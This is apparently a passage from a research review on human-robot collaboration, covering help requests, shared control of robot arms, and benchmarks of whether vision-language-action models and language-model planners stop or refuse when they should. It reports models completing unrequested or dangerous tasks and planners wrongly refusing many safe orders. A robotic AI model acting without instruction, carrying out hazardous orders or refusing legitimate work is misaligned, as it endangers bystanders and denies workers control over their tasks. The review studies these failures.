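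*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) warns that a robot designed only to ensure that its set of candidate actions includes the right one may overburden people with requests. It therefore limits the rate of help requests as well as the rate of errors. But someone still has to choose the limit on requests, and these tests give little basis for doing so. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly observes that the field prioritizes coverage guarantees over other properties that decision-makers may want.

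Asking for help could raise or lower trust in the robot. A question about two bowls may reassure a person that the robot notices ambiguity, but repeated questions may make it seem incompetent. Some people in the tangram experiment felt that a robot asking for help was passing its work to them.

Impatience could also undermine KnowNo's guaranteed success rate, which assumes that the person answers every question correctly. Someone who has answered forty sensible questions may pick the first option on the forty-first without reading it. To detect this, researchers would need to have people work with the robot for whole shifts and record how the speed and accuracy of their answers change.

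## User studies of switching control between person and robot

When real people share control with a robot, they may be looking elsewhere, misread the situation or prefer to do the job by hand.

### Five patterns

Designers combine five patterns for transferring control, and each makes different demands on the person.

| Pattern | What the person must notice | What the person must do in time |
|---|---|---|
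| Approval before action | A mistake in the plan | Reject or change the plan before starting the robot |
| Robot-initiated request | The request, and the problem behind it | Answer or take over while help is still useful |
| Person-initiated override | The trouble itself, without any prompt | Stop or steer the robot before it does damage |
| Continuous blending | How far the robot is following their input | Keep correcting, or take over fully if the robot pulls the wrong way |
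| Return of control | That the robot is about to move by itself again | Get clear, and make sure the robot registers what has changed |

Approval puts the person under the least time pressure, because the robot does not move until they agree. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the approval step proposed for RoboGPT. Its interface uses GPT-5.1 to turn a typed request, such as clearing a table, into a list of steps for two robot arms. The person can play the plan in a physics simulation, then reword the request, reorder the steps or change positions before running it on the real arms. In an experiment with 35 people, participants felt more in control and found the robot more transparent than with a version that hid the plan. However, people who feel in control can still miss a mistake in the plan, and a simulation will not show later changes in the workspace,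 such as a colleague reaching across the table.

If the robot requests that the person take over, the person doesn't have to watch it constantly, but they can't choose when the request comes. Someone busy with other work must first find out where the robot is and what has gone wrong. If the person's and robot's commands are blended, the person is already steering but may not be able to tell which part of the movement is theirs.

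The return of control is easy to overlook, and some systems signal who is in control. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), the user moves a robotic hand with their own arm. The hand grips an object by itself and says "grasped" through a headset. The user then has full control, nods to operate a tool and shakes their head to release it. The two-armed system in *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the operator a tactile cue through the handle when the robot starts to assist, and returns control when the assistance ends.

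The robot also needs information about what the person did while in control. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) points out that when a person fixes a problem by hand, a language model's plan does not reflect the change. If a worker puts a dropped bolt in the tray, the model may still send the arm to look for it on the floor. The proposed system therefore reports the repaired state to the model before planning resumes.

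### A walking robot that learned when to ask

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested help requests on people who had other work to do. The researchers, most of them at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked 20 people to supervise Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, as it explored an outdoor area. The robot used conventional navigation software, not a language model, to build a map, choose unexplored places and plan routes around obstacles. If it got stuck or went back over old ground, a participant could mark a point on the map for it to walk to, and it then continued alone. Throughout, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels.

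Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it sent an alert whenever it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned policy decided when to ask.

The policy is a neural network that takes in the robot's recent movements, its progress and a map of nearby obstacles. During training, it learned to predict how well the robot would progress alone and how much a person's intervention would help. In the Spot sessions, it issued alerts mostly when the robot was unlikely to progress alone. In those situations, alerts were more frequent when a person was likely to help. An uncertainty threshold is based only on how well the robot is likely to do alone.

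The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, adjusting its choices to earn more points. Its training data came from 134 simulated missions based on an earlier experiment in which people had helped a robot through tunnels. The policy gained 1 point for each step on which the robot explored new ground and lost 1 otherwise. An alert earned between 6 and 11 points if the person's intervention led to progress and lost 1 point if it did not. The scoring did not separately penalize use of the person's time, which the cost rule discussed earlier represents as *c*. It therefore discouraged useless alerts, but not useful ones that came at a bad moment for the person.

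| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 | < 0.001 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 | 0.042 |
| Alerts that led to progress | – | 47% | 63% | 0.048 |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 | 0.056 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 | < 0.001 |
| Trust (Muir's questionnaire) | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 | 0.331 |

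With the learned policy, the robot explored 19% more ground than without alerts and 14% more than with fixed thresholds, and workload was significantly lower than in either of those conditions. Multiplying the averages suggests that most of the alerts removed were ones that did not lead to progress. With fixed thresholds, roughly 8 alerts per session led to progress and 9 did not, compared with roughly 7 and 4 with the learned policy.

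Alerts triggered by fixed thresholds interrupted participants every 35 seconds on average, yet average workload was lower than with no alerts. Without alerts, participants had to keep glancing at the map while they checked photographs. They said that alerts reduced this monitoring, which may explain the lower workload. They also said that alerts helped most when they were concentrating on the photographs.

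Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it was slightly higher with fixed thresholds because those alerts had consistent triggers that fitted people's expectations. Participants judged that the robot needed help when it stopped, slowed down or retraced its steps, and much the same signs triggered the fixed alerts. A learned alert may come while the robot is walking, or not come when it has stopped, for reasons the participant cannot see.

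This explanation is plausible, but the difference it addresses could easily be chance, since it is 0.25 points and individual scores had a standard deviation of nearly 1. A better test would compare two equally useful sets of alerts, only one with visible triggers, and measure how quickly people responded. The trust scores may also have a simpler explanation. The robot navigated equally well by itself in all three conditions, so people who were rating its abilities had no reason to change their answers.

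The participants were mostly novices, and they supervised the robot from a distance. A late response left some ground unexplored, whereas beside a robot arm it could injure someone.

### Steering a vision-language-action model

A person who helps Spot gives it a destination and leaves the walking to the robot. With a robot arm, the person may have to correct the movement itself. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three ways of combining a person's joystick commands with the output of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. All three use the same formula:

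executed movement = α × model's movement + (1 − α) × person's movement

When the person leaves the joystick alone, α is 1 and the model has full control. When the person moves it, α depends on the method:

- Under takeover, α falls to 0, so the person has full control.
- Under fixed blending, α is 0.5.
- Under agreement-weighted blending, α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two movements.

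If the model commands the arm to move left and the person pushes equally hard to the right, fixed blending cancels the two commands and the arm stands still. Under agreement weighting, cos θ is −1 and α is about 0.002, so the arm follows the person. If the two movements are at right angles, α is 0.5 and the arm moves diagonally. This can be dangerous near an obstacle, because the model's path and the person's path may each avoid it while their average runs into it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of blending carry this risk.

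Fourteen people tried the methods in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm. They did not know which method was active. The tasks included putting cups on plates, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup.

| | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
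| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Fixed blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-weighted blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, every combination of person and model did much better than either alone, and people steered for less than half of the time. In simulation, fixed blending did not help, probably because one task required people to push against the model for a long stretch. Manual control did poorly partly because participants watched even the real arm through a webcam. Expert users in the same room as the robot completed every attempt under manual control, although on different tasks.

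The model resumed control as soon as the joystick was still, so a person who paused to think would give the arm back without meaning to. On the real arm, the model had to wait five seconds before reversing a person's gripper command, to prevent accidental drops.

### Assistron

Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the same model in *Assistron* but have the robot request help at particular moments. They observed that such models usually reach for the right object and then fail on contact, for example by closing the gripper slightly too far to one side. Assistron therefore switches between three modes. In automatic mode, the model moves the arm according to a spoken request. In voice mode, the system records a new request. In assisted mode, the person steers with a joystick while the model helps shape the movement.

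Assistron switches to assisted mode when an image-recognition network detects from the robot's wrist camera that contact is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper. It then notifies the person on a screen and through the joystick, and suspends the model's gripper command, so the person does not have to react within a second or two. The model continues once the person has completed the grasp or release and stopped steering. People can also step in at any time by moving the joystick. They need this option because the image network classified only 81% of test images correctly, so they cannot rely on the robot to request help every time.

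In assisted mode, Assistron treats the joystick command as an imprecise measurement of the movement the person wants:

Pr(movement given command) ∝ Pr(command given movement) × Pr(movement)

The last term represents the movements that are likely according to the model. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the model would move the gripper 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the joystick indicates 4 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If both follow bell curves, each estimate is weighted in inverse proportion to its variance, so the person's command gets 90% of the weight and the gripper moves 4.6 cm. If the model's standard deviation were also 1 cm, the two would have equal weight and the gripper would move 7 cm. The person therefore has less influence when the model predicts a movement with high confidence, even if that prediction is wrong.

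Seventeen novices used Assistron to tidy a table to match a picture. They had seven minutes to open a drawer, put a small set of objects in the right places and insert a pen and a tube of toothpaste into two cups. They also tried the task with the joystick alone and with the model alone, which they directed by voice.

The loose objects were a grape, which belonged in the drawer, and an avocado, which belonged in a box.

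| | Joystick alone | Model alone | Assistron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed | 96.3% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
| Average time (seconds) | 306 | Always ran out of time | 325 |

With Assistron, people gave active input for 56.5% of the time, 41.7% with the joystick and 14.8% by voice. Song and colleagues write that this halves the time spent in active control, but the average time fell by 40%, from about 306 seconds to 183. Joystick use alone fell by more than half, to about 135 seconds.

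Participants found Assistron less mentally and physically demanding than the joystick. They also rated it as easier and quicker, although it was in fact slightly slower, and were more willing to use it again. But they trusted it less than the joystick and gave it a lower score on an item labelled "Wanted", apparently about whether the robot did what they wanted. The lower trust seems reasonable, because the model sometimes pursued the wrong goal. In one case, it stayed at the drawer after a participant had told it to fetch the grape, and the participant had to pull the arm away. People can evidently prefer a robot they trust less if it saves them enough effort.

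Song and colleagues also report that people who were slower with the joystick saved more time with Assistron (r = 0.76). Some of this correlation is a statistical artifact, because a person who happened to have a bad joystick run would appear to save a lot of time with almost any other method. Assistron is intended for people with motor impairments, but all 17 participants were able-bodied.

### How people gave orders to GPT-4 robots

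Assistron's users could correct the arm by hand when verbal instructions failed, but participants in *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy* (Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) could only speak to the robots. Variable autonomy means that a robot's independence changes with the situation. Twelve people in virtual-reality headsets directed three simulated robots, each with its own instance of GPT-4, through seven tasks. In one task, two robots had to flip a bed together after somebody had removed the vase standing on it. Participants saw only a picture of the desired result, so that written instructions would not influence how they spoke.

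GPT-4 could respond to a request by asking a question or by triggering a prewritten action, such as moving or picking something up. Person and robot could have passed control back and forth in conversation, but all the participants treated the robots as recipients of instructions. Some gave terse commands, while others made polite requests and corrected themselves mid-sentence. The more conversational participants were more likely to ask a robot for advice, but even they seldom did.

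Some participants did not answer the robots' questions directly. When a robot asked where it should put the vase, one participant said "on the ground", while another gave a complete new command that began with the robot's name. In interviews, some participants said they had doubted that the robots would understand a reply. One thought that a robot might have forgotten its question by the time the answer came. A robot that asks for help should therefore be able to recognise a new command as an answer.

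Participants also differed in how much they delegated. One gave all three robots coordinated instructions in a single turn. Others broke every task into tiny steps and compared the experience to talking to a dog or a young child. Participants generally chose how complex to make their instructions at the start and kept to that level, even after a robot failed. Their reliance thus depended more on what they expected of robots than on how these robots performed.

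It was hard to predict when the robots would act on their own. One asked for permission to approach an object that the participant had just told it to pick up. Another took three plates to the bin, one after the other, without asking. The robots could also act on outdated information. One refused to fetch a key from behind a glass pane, even though the participant had since had a door opened, and went only when the participant explained this. As with the dropped bolt, the person had changed the situation, but the model's next decision did not take the change into account.

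Speech was also too slow for emergencies. Participants often started talking again before a robot had replied, and Lakhnati and colleagues conclude that the normal voice channel is unsuitable for intervening. They propose a button that stops a robot immediately, whatever the language model is doing. An unreliable internet connection caused part of the delay, and the model dates from 2023. Current systems may therefore respond faster, though people's habits of speaking to robots may change more slowly.

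### Testing the rule "defer to people"

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, propose the design rule "defer to people". They argue that because people are responsible for what an automated system does, they must be able to direct it and take full control. They add that designers should help people resist the system's influence when it is wrong. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to regain control, in two crashes that killed 346 people.

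Jalaeian and colleagues drew fourteen rules, including this one, from a review of 120 articles and revised them after practitioners had tried them. They acknowledge that the rules still need empirical testing. The user studies provide a partial test because they include people who were distracted, unskilled or unwilling to help.

A distracted person may be unable to use the control they formally have. In the Spot sessions without alerts, participants could intervene at any time, yet the robot explored the least ground and workload was highest. Jalaeian and colleagues anticipate this problem in a companion rule that people need both the ability and the time to intervene. A robot that defers to a busy person therefore needs to get their attention and have something safe to do until they respond. Holding a gripper still above a table is usually safe, but other situations need a different way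 of stopping.

The rule works less well with people who are less able than the robot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports the tunnel experiment that supplied training data for Spot's alert policy. In the experiment, which involved no language model, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention and compared the result with leaving the robot alone.

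People with moderate or substantial experience improved the robot's results overall, but the 11 novices did not improve them significantly (p = 0.13). In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices tended to step in early, whereas experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants (6.8) and well above those with moderate experience (4.2), so a robot that defers to whoever sounds most certain would often defer to the wrong person. Only 19 people answered the confidence question.

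People may also lack the physical skill to take control of a robot. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), people who steered a two-armed construction robot entirely by hand rarely succeeded, because coordinating both arms was too complex. They did better when they identified the target and guided the rough movements while the robot handled the precise parts. A fully automatic, rule-based mode did best, but under predefined laboratory conditions. For someone who cannot operate such a machine by hand, being able to stop it, change its target or reject its plan is much more useful than full manual control.

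These results suggest that a robot should not hand every difficult movement to a person, but they give no reason to stop people from overruling it. A robot can keep control of the tasks it does best by default and still yield when a person insists. If it expects the intervention to make things worse, it can say so without blocking the person. A message such as "I am still trying another route" might have persuaded some novices in the tunnel experiment to wait, though nobody has tested this. Most participants in that experiment also preferred the robot to ask for help, which would spare novices from having to judge when to intervene.

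Blending complicates the rule, because a person who is steering may still not have full control. In Zhou's experiment, takeover was the only method that always gave the person full control, and it had the highest success rate and the most first-place votes on the real arm. Agreement-weighted blending gives the person nearly full control when they push directly against the model, but not when they push sideways. Assistron has no separate mode in which the joystick alone moves the arm, but Song and colleagues suggest that a future version could fall back to direct control when the person's commands conflict with the model's predictions.

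People may also be able to help but unwilling to do so. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, describe MICoBot, a household robot that uses GPT-4o to negotiate who does each step of a task. It compares two costs:

cost of the robot doing the step = robot's expected time, including the time lost if it fails

cost of the person doing the step = person's expected time × *w* / *h*

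Here *w* is how much more a person's time is worth than the robot's, and *h* is the chance that the person will agree to help, which a language model estimates from the conversation so far. Suppose *w* is 2, and a step would take the robot 40 seconds on average and the person 10. If *h* is 0.8, the person's 10 seconds count as 25, which is less than the robot's 40, so the robot asks for help. If the person has been grumbling and *h* drops to 0.4, the 10 seconds count as 50 and the robot tries the step itself.

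MICoBot also follows a person's explicit wishes about who should do a step, unless the robot can't do it, in which case it explains why. In trials with 18 people, more than 75% preferred MICoBot to the alternatives. However, its calculation accounts for how willing people are to help but assumes that they can do every step perfectly. Spot's alert policy estimates how useful a person's help would be but not how willing they are to give it, and a workplace robot would need to estimate both.

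Even accurate estimates would not settle every case. Zhou and colleagues also tested their methods with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robots. On the real arm, sharing control with the model made him about 16% faster with equal success, but he found manual control less demanding and ranked it first. They point out that he had no training with the shared methods and might come to like them better. But if the arm is meant to let him do things for himself, saving a few seconds is a poor reason to take manual control away from him.

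## Tests of whether robots stop or refuse when they should

A robot that abandons a task when a person tells it to stop may drop what it is holding. To keep still without dropping the object, a vision-language-action model has to output a command for zero arm movement and a gripper command that keeps the object in place.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, point out that each demonstration in the usual training starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, so the model never sees an example in which it should wait. They gave six models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. None of the models stayed still in any of its 200 trials, and five completed an unrequested task in 31% to 94% of trials. On a real robot, an empty instruction could come from a speech recogniser that missed a sentence.

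### Stopping partway through a task

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to break off a task in progress in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, in simulated household scenes. In each test they prohibited one task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack or turning on a stove, and retrained the model to avoid it. The original model then began the prohibited task, and the retrained model replaced it in the same arm, either shortly after the gripper first closed or about halfway from there to completion. The paper calls this switch a "takeover", but no person took control or told the robot to stop.

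Some retrained models avoided a task when they controlled the robot from the start but completed it when they took over midway. A model trained to return the arm to its home position never turned on the stove when it had control from the start, but it did so in 97.5% of trials when it took over early and in all trials when it took over midway. In the wine bottle task, the same method prevented completion after every switch, but the bottle was dropped or fell in 65% of the midway trials, so a completion rate of zero does not show that the robot stopped safely.

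Liu and colleagues' own method, SAFI, teaches the model what to do instead. It takes demonstrations of the prohibited task and replaces the recorded arm movements with commands for zero movement. The gripper command stays as it was at that moment, so a closed gripper remains closed. The model learns from these altered demonstrations and from unaltered demonstrations of permitted tasks, while training minimises

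total error = error in holding still during the prohibited task + error in moving normally during permitted tasks

Each error is the average absolute difference between the model's commands and the target commands. Without the first term, the model still finished the prohibited task in nearly every trial, and without the second it could no longer do any of the permitted tasks.

| Model in charge after the switch | Prohibited task completed | Trials with a drop or fall |
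|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained away from the prohibited movements | 31.9% | 19.9% |
| Taught to return home | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% |

The other retrained models are a fairer comparison for SAFI than the original model, because most of the original model's recorded falls happened while it was successfully putting objects in a basket. SAFI's success rate on permitted tasks stayed at 93% to 97%.

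The effect of the holding examples depended on which part of the demonstration they came from. When Liu and colleagues took them only from before the gripper first closed, the model avoided the prohibited task from the start but completed it in at least 98.7% of trials after a switch. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole demonstration cut this to 0.6%. The model apparently needs training examples of stopping while it is holding something.

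SAFI's remaining failures came almost entirely from one task, moving a bowl onto a plate. After a midway switch, the model completed this task in 27.5% of trials, or 37.5% when the trials ran twice as long. At the end of the longer trials, the gripper was still touching the bowl in only about a third of cases. None of these releases was recorded as a drop, because an object had to end up more than 10 centimetres lower and away from its goal to count.

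A scripted hold, which outputs zero movement and an unchanged gripper command, never completed this task and never lost contact with the bowl. This comparison favours the script because Liu and colleagues included only tasks on which a scripted hold worked. They also tested only one model, in simulation, with one training run per method.

Holding still suits only some tasks. Liu and colleagues note that when an object is unstable or physical contact has already begun, the robot may need to make a controlled movement, such as putting the object down. For example, an arm that is pressing somebody's hand against a bench should back away.

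### Instructions that do not fit the scene

A robot may also need to stop or refuse because an instruction rests on a false premise, such as a request for a teapot when there is no teapot. The robot can stop pursuing the task, carry on and complete something, or carry on and fail. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) calls the last of these "Failed Persistence". If researchers count only completed tasks, they can't distinguish it from a refusal.

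The researchers built 1,413 conflicting instructions from simulated household tasks and tested eight vision-language-action models on them. They paired each run with another in which the same model started from the same position but received a valid instruction. The models succeeded in 79% to 99% of runs with valid instructions. With conflicting instructions, they still completed the original task in 22.5% (OpenVLA) to 77.2% (π0.5) of runs. The examples in this table are invented, and the rates are averages over the eight models.

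| Conflict | Example | Original task still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Within the instruction | "Put the bowl on the plate without moving it" | 70% |
| Missing object | "Put the teapot on the plate", with no teapot | 64% |
| Wrong position | "Take the bowl left of the plate", when it is on the right | 51% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the cabinet in the bowl" | 47% |

Hou and colleagues then looked at runs in which a model failed under a conflict but had succeeded with the valid instruction. On average, the arm still made 59% to 74% of its normal approach towards the original object, and its movements were only 13% to 37% less intense. If the robot had stopped, these figures would be close to 0% and 100% respectively. Hou and colleagues also found the first 20 movements closely resembled normal ones. This is weaker evidence, because both runs start from the same position, so even a motionless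 arm would be fairly near the normal path at first.

However, completing the original task is sometimes right. If a worker asks for the wrench on the left and the only wrench is on the right, the worker probably still wants it. The completion rates therefore overstate how often the models did something unwelcome.

Adding warnings to the instruction did little to help. When Hou and colleagues told the models to check the premises first, π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 21 percentage points on conflicting tasks, but also by 39 points on valid ones. Jang and colleagues added "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. None of their six models stayed still, and the addition cut one model's success on valid instructions from 75.5% to 1%. The models seem to treat these warnings as part of the task description rather than as a condition for acting.

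Models that plan in words respond much better to warnings. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39% of them. When several objects fitted the description, the six models held back only 2.6% of the time on average and usually picked one. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding a rule and examples to the prompt raised the rate for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model designed for robots, from 18.2% to 93.6%. But every instruction in the test called for holding back, so a planner that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

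### Unsafe orders

An instruction can also be feasible but dangerous. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading language models five harmful tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of these requests in text but 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated arm. On a real arm, six of the models refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they steered the gripper directly.

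Poor vision explains part of this, since some models mistook a doll for a bag. But telling the models what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate in simulation. The models also rarely reconsidered once they had started. Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real arm came during the task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already visible in the first image.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) uses orders that sound harmless but have a danger hidden in the scene. In one task, the operator asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. Six models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when Alt asked them in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. Three models with publicly released weights account for the rise. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. Two OpenAI models stayed at or below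 10% throughout.

In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model had flagged the danger before going ahead, so recognising a hazard does not ensure that a model will stop. Models that had first refused also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

The two studies had different results for proprietary models, which refused much less often in Sun's robot tests but did not become measurably less safe in Alt's. The tasks and measures also differed. Sun and colleagues counted refusals, whereas Alt counted dangerous actions that the robot carried out, so a robot that tried a dangerous action and failed would look worse in Sun's study.

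Training can reduce dangerous behaviour in vision-language-action models. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) added refusal examples to the training of π0 and tested it on a real robot. Completion of hazardous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0% before, 47.4% after). The steady success rate matters because a robot that had become worse at all tasks would also complete fewer hazardous ones.

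### How people judge a refusal

In *When Robots Say No: The Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark*, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked people what they thought of robots that refuse. (The firefighting experiment described earlier is a separate study with the same main title.) They gave 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, ten short written scenarios, such as a supervisor asking a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, participants read one of three responses, chosen at random, and rated the robot.

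| Response | In the crate scenario | Average trust over all scenarios (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The robot lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | The robot says it is worried that the lift could harm itself or others | 6.11 |
| Constructive refusal | The robot says it cannot lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly | 6.20 |

Participants clearly preferred refusal to compliance, but they trusted the constructive and empathic refusals almost equally. They rated the constructive refusal safest and the empathic one most empathetic. The study did not include a blunt "no", so it cannot show whether the considerate wording increased trust or whether any refusal would have been trusted as much.

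The scenarios also made the danger obvious, but a worker who has not noticed that a crate is overloaded may think the robot is just being stubborn. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. Both findings can be true if people welcome refusals only when they can see the reason.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also built a simulation in which software agents comply, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. When an agent followed a simple rule of refusing whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold, 25.8% of risky commands led to harm. A trained agent reduced this to 0.5% but refused 19 times per episode, compared with 11 under the rule. Based on the reported shares of justified refusals, about four of the trained agent's refusals per episode were unnecessary, compared with about one under the rule.

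With unfamiliar simulated people and conditions, harm rates for the four main trained agents rose from below 2% to between 8% and 11%, and all four refused more often. According to the abstract, ruling out risky actions in advance "eliminates unsafe compliance", but the agent with this safeguard still caused harm on 1.3% of risky commands in familiar conditions and 8.3% in unfamiliar ones. The simulation calculates trust from a formula fitted to the ratings, so its trust figures are not further evidence of how people react.

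### Wrong refusals and human authority

The case for refusal is strongest when the robot has information the person lacks. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Mayol-Cuevas, 2022) gives the example of a smart drill that stops before it hits a pipe marked on the floor plans. The earlier theoretical argument for obedience relied partly on workers noticing their own mistaken orders, which they can't do if they don't know about the pipe. But the plans may be out of date, and the drill would then prevent legitimate work.

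Even a fairly accurate safety check can produce mostly wrong refusals, because most orders are safe. *MADRA* (2025) reports that a safety prompt made a household planner reject 85% of unsafe instructions but also up to 40% of safe ones. If 5 of every 1,000 orders in a workshop were unsafe (an invented figure), a planner with those rates would correctly refuse about 4 orders and wrongly refuse about 400, so only about 1% of its refusals would be right. Even if it wrongly refused just 1% of safe orders, it would still make about 10 wrong refusals for every 4 correct ones. Workers would soon learn to insist on their orders without listening to the robot's reason for refusing.

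Disobedience can annoy people even when it does not harm the work. Mayol-Cuevas describes a handheld robot that predicted where its user wanted to place a block and deliberately chose another valid place. Users reported significantly more frustration, presumably because the robot had overruled a choice that was theirs to make.

How much authority a person loses depends on what the robot refuses to do. A supervisor can still unload a crate or find another way to move it if the robot declines to lift it, but cannot correct a robot that refuses to stop or give up the controls. A robot should therefore be much freer to decline an action than to resist a stop. The difference is smaller for someone who relies on the robot, such as a user with quadriplegia, because they may have no other way to do the task if it refuses.

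Designers also have to decide what a robot should do when a person insists. A robot that always gives in offers little protection, but if it never gives in, people cannot overrule a wrong refusal. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to state the danger and then comply if the risk falls only on the person giving the order. In one of Alt's tasks, the robot is asked to mix a solution from bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which together give off chlorine gas. Under this compromise the robot would still refuse, because a supervisor cannot accept that risk for everyone else in the room.

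### Learned stops and emergency stops

A learned stop, such as SAFI's, comes from the same model that moves the arm. It can take into account what the gripper is holding, but it may fail when the scene differs from the training examples. SAFI stops only the tasks that its designers prohibited during training. A worker cannot use it to interrupt a permitted task when somebody walks into the robot's path.

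An independent emergency stop, triggered by a button or a sensor, works outside the language model. It can stop the robot without understanding the task, but it therefore cannot recognise an unsafe order. It can also make the robot drop what it is holding if cutting the power opens the gripper.

Jang and colleagues conclude that something outside the model must ensure that a robot acts only on valid instructions. Blocking all movement when the instruction is empty would not be enough, because the models completed unrequested tasks about as often with meaningless instructions such as "xxx" as with empty ones. Jang and colleagues therefore tested a gate that compares the model's first planned movements with those it would plan for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. For five of the six models, the gate stopped at least 96% of runs with empty or meaningless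 instructions and at most 5% of runs with valid ones. For the sixth, π0.5, it stopped 22% of runs with valid instructions and let through 34% of those with "xxx", so engineers would have to test such a gate on each model they use.

In tasks where holding still is safe, a person or sensor could trigger a small separate program that ignores the model's output and keeps the arm still and the gripper closed. The robot would still need an emergency stop in case that program or the motors failed.

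## Surveys of when people want explanations and what they want to hear

People accept a refusal more readily when they can see the reason for it, but a robot that explained every movement would be tiresome to work with. Researchers have used questionnaires to ask which actions people want a robot to explain and what they want it to say. Respondents usually read about a robot or watch one on video, and any explanations they rate are ones the researchers wrote in advance.

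### Failures and surprises

Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, showed 372 people a video of a Baxter robot failing to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, which the viewers did not know. Across six versions, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it while repeatedly moving its arm towards it, and in half of them it also shook its head. Respondents wanted an explanation in every version. The gestures also confused people, who took the headshake for disobedience and could not tell what the arm movement was for.

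*Reasons People Want Explanations* also groups respondents by why they wanted an explanation. For 98 people (26%), the failure had not matched their expectations, and 82 (22%) wanted to know whether the robot could and would do the task correctly. Forty-three wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 21 wanted to correct a mistake they might have made. According to *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (2021), the fuller account of the experiment, people wanted a concise summary on the spot, with answers to a few follow-up questions. A repeat of the experiment 15 months later supported the main conclusions.

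The robot failed in all six versions, so these answers do not show whether people also want to hear about successes. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues asked 186 people how a robot should respond after each of 16 filmed situations. Four of the videos listed in their data repository, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024), show ordinary successes. The other twelve show errors, inabilities such as a broken wrist, uncertainty, inefficient behaviour, breaches of social norms and unforeseen circumstances. An explanation was always among the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot simply did its job. People rated apologies and requests for help as suitable in far fewer situations.

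Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested whether surprise predicts the wish for an explanation. They showed 33 students, researchers and teaching staff a picture of a robot in a kitchen. Each participant then read three to six scenarios, each with a household task and an action that the user would probably not expect. In the paper's main example, the user asks the robot to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table than to the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it.

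For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). For someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation, one more point of surprise would raise that chance to about 77%.

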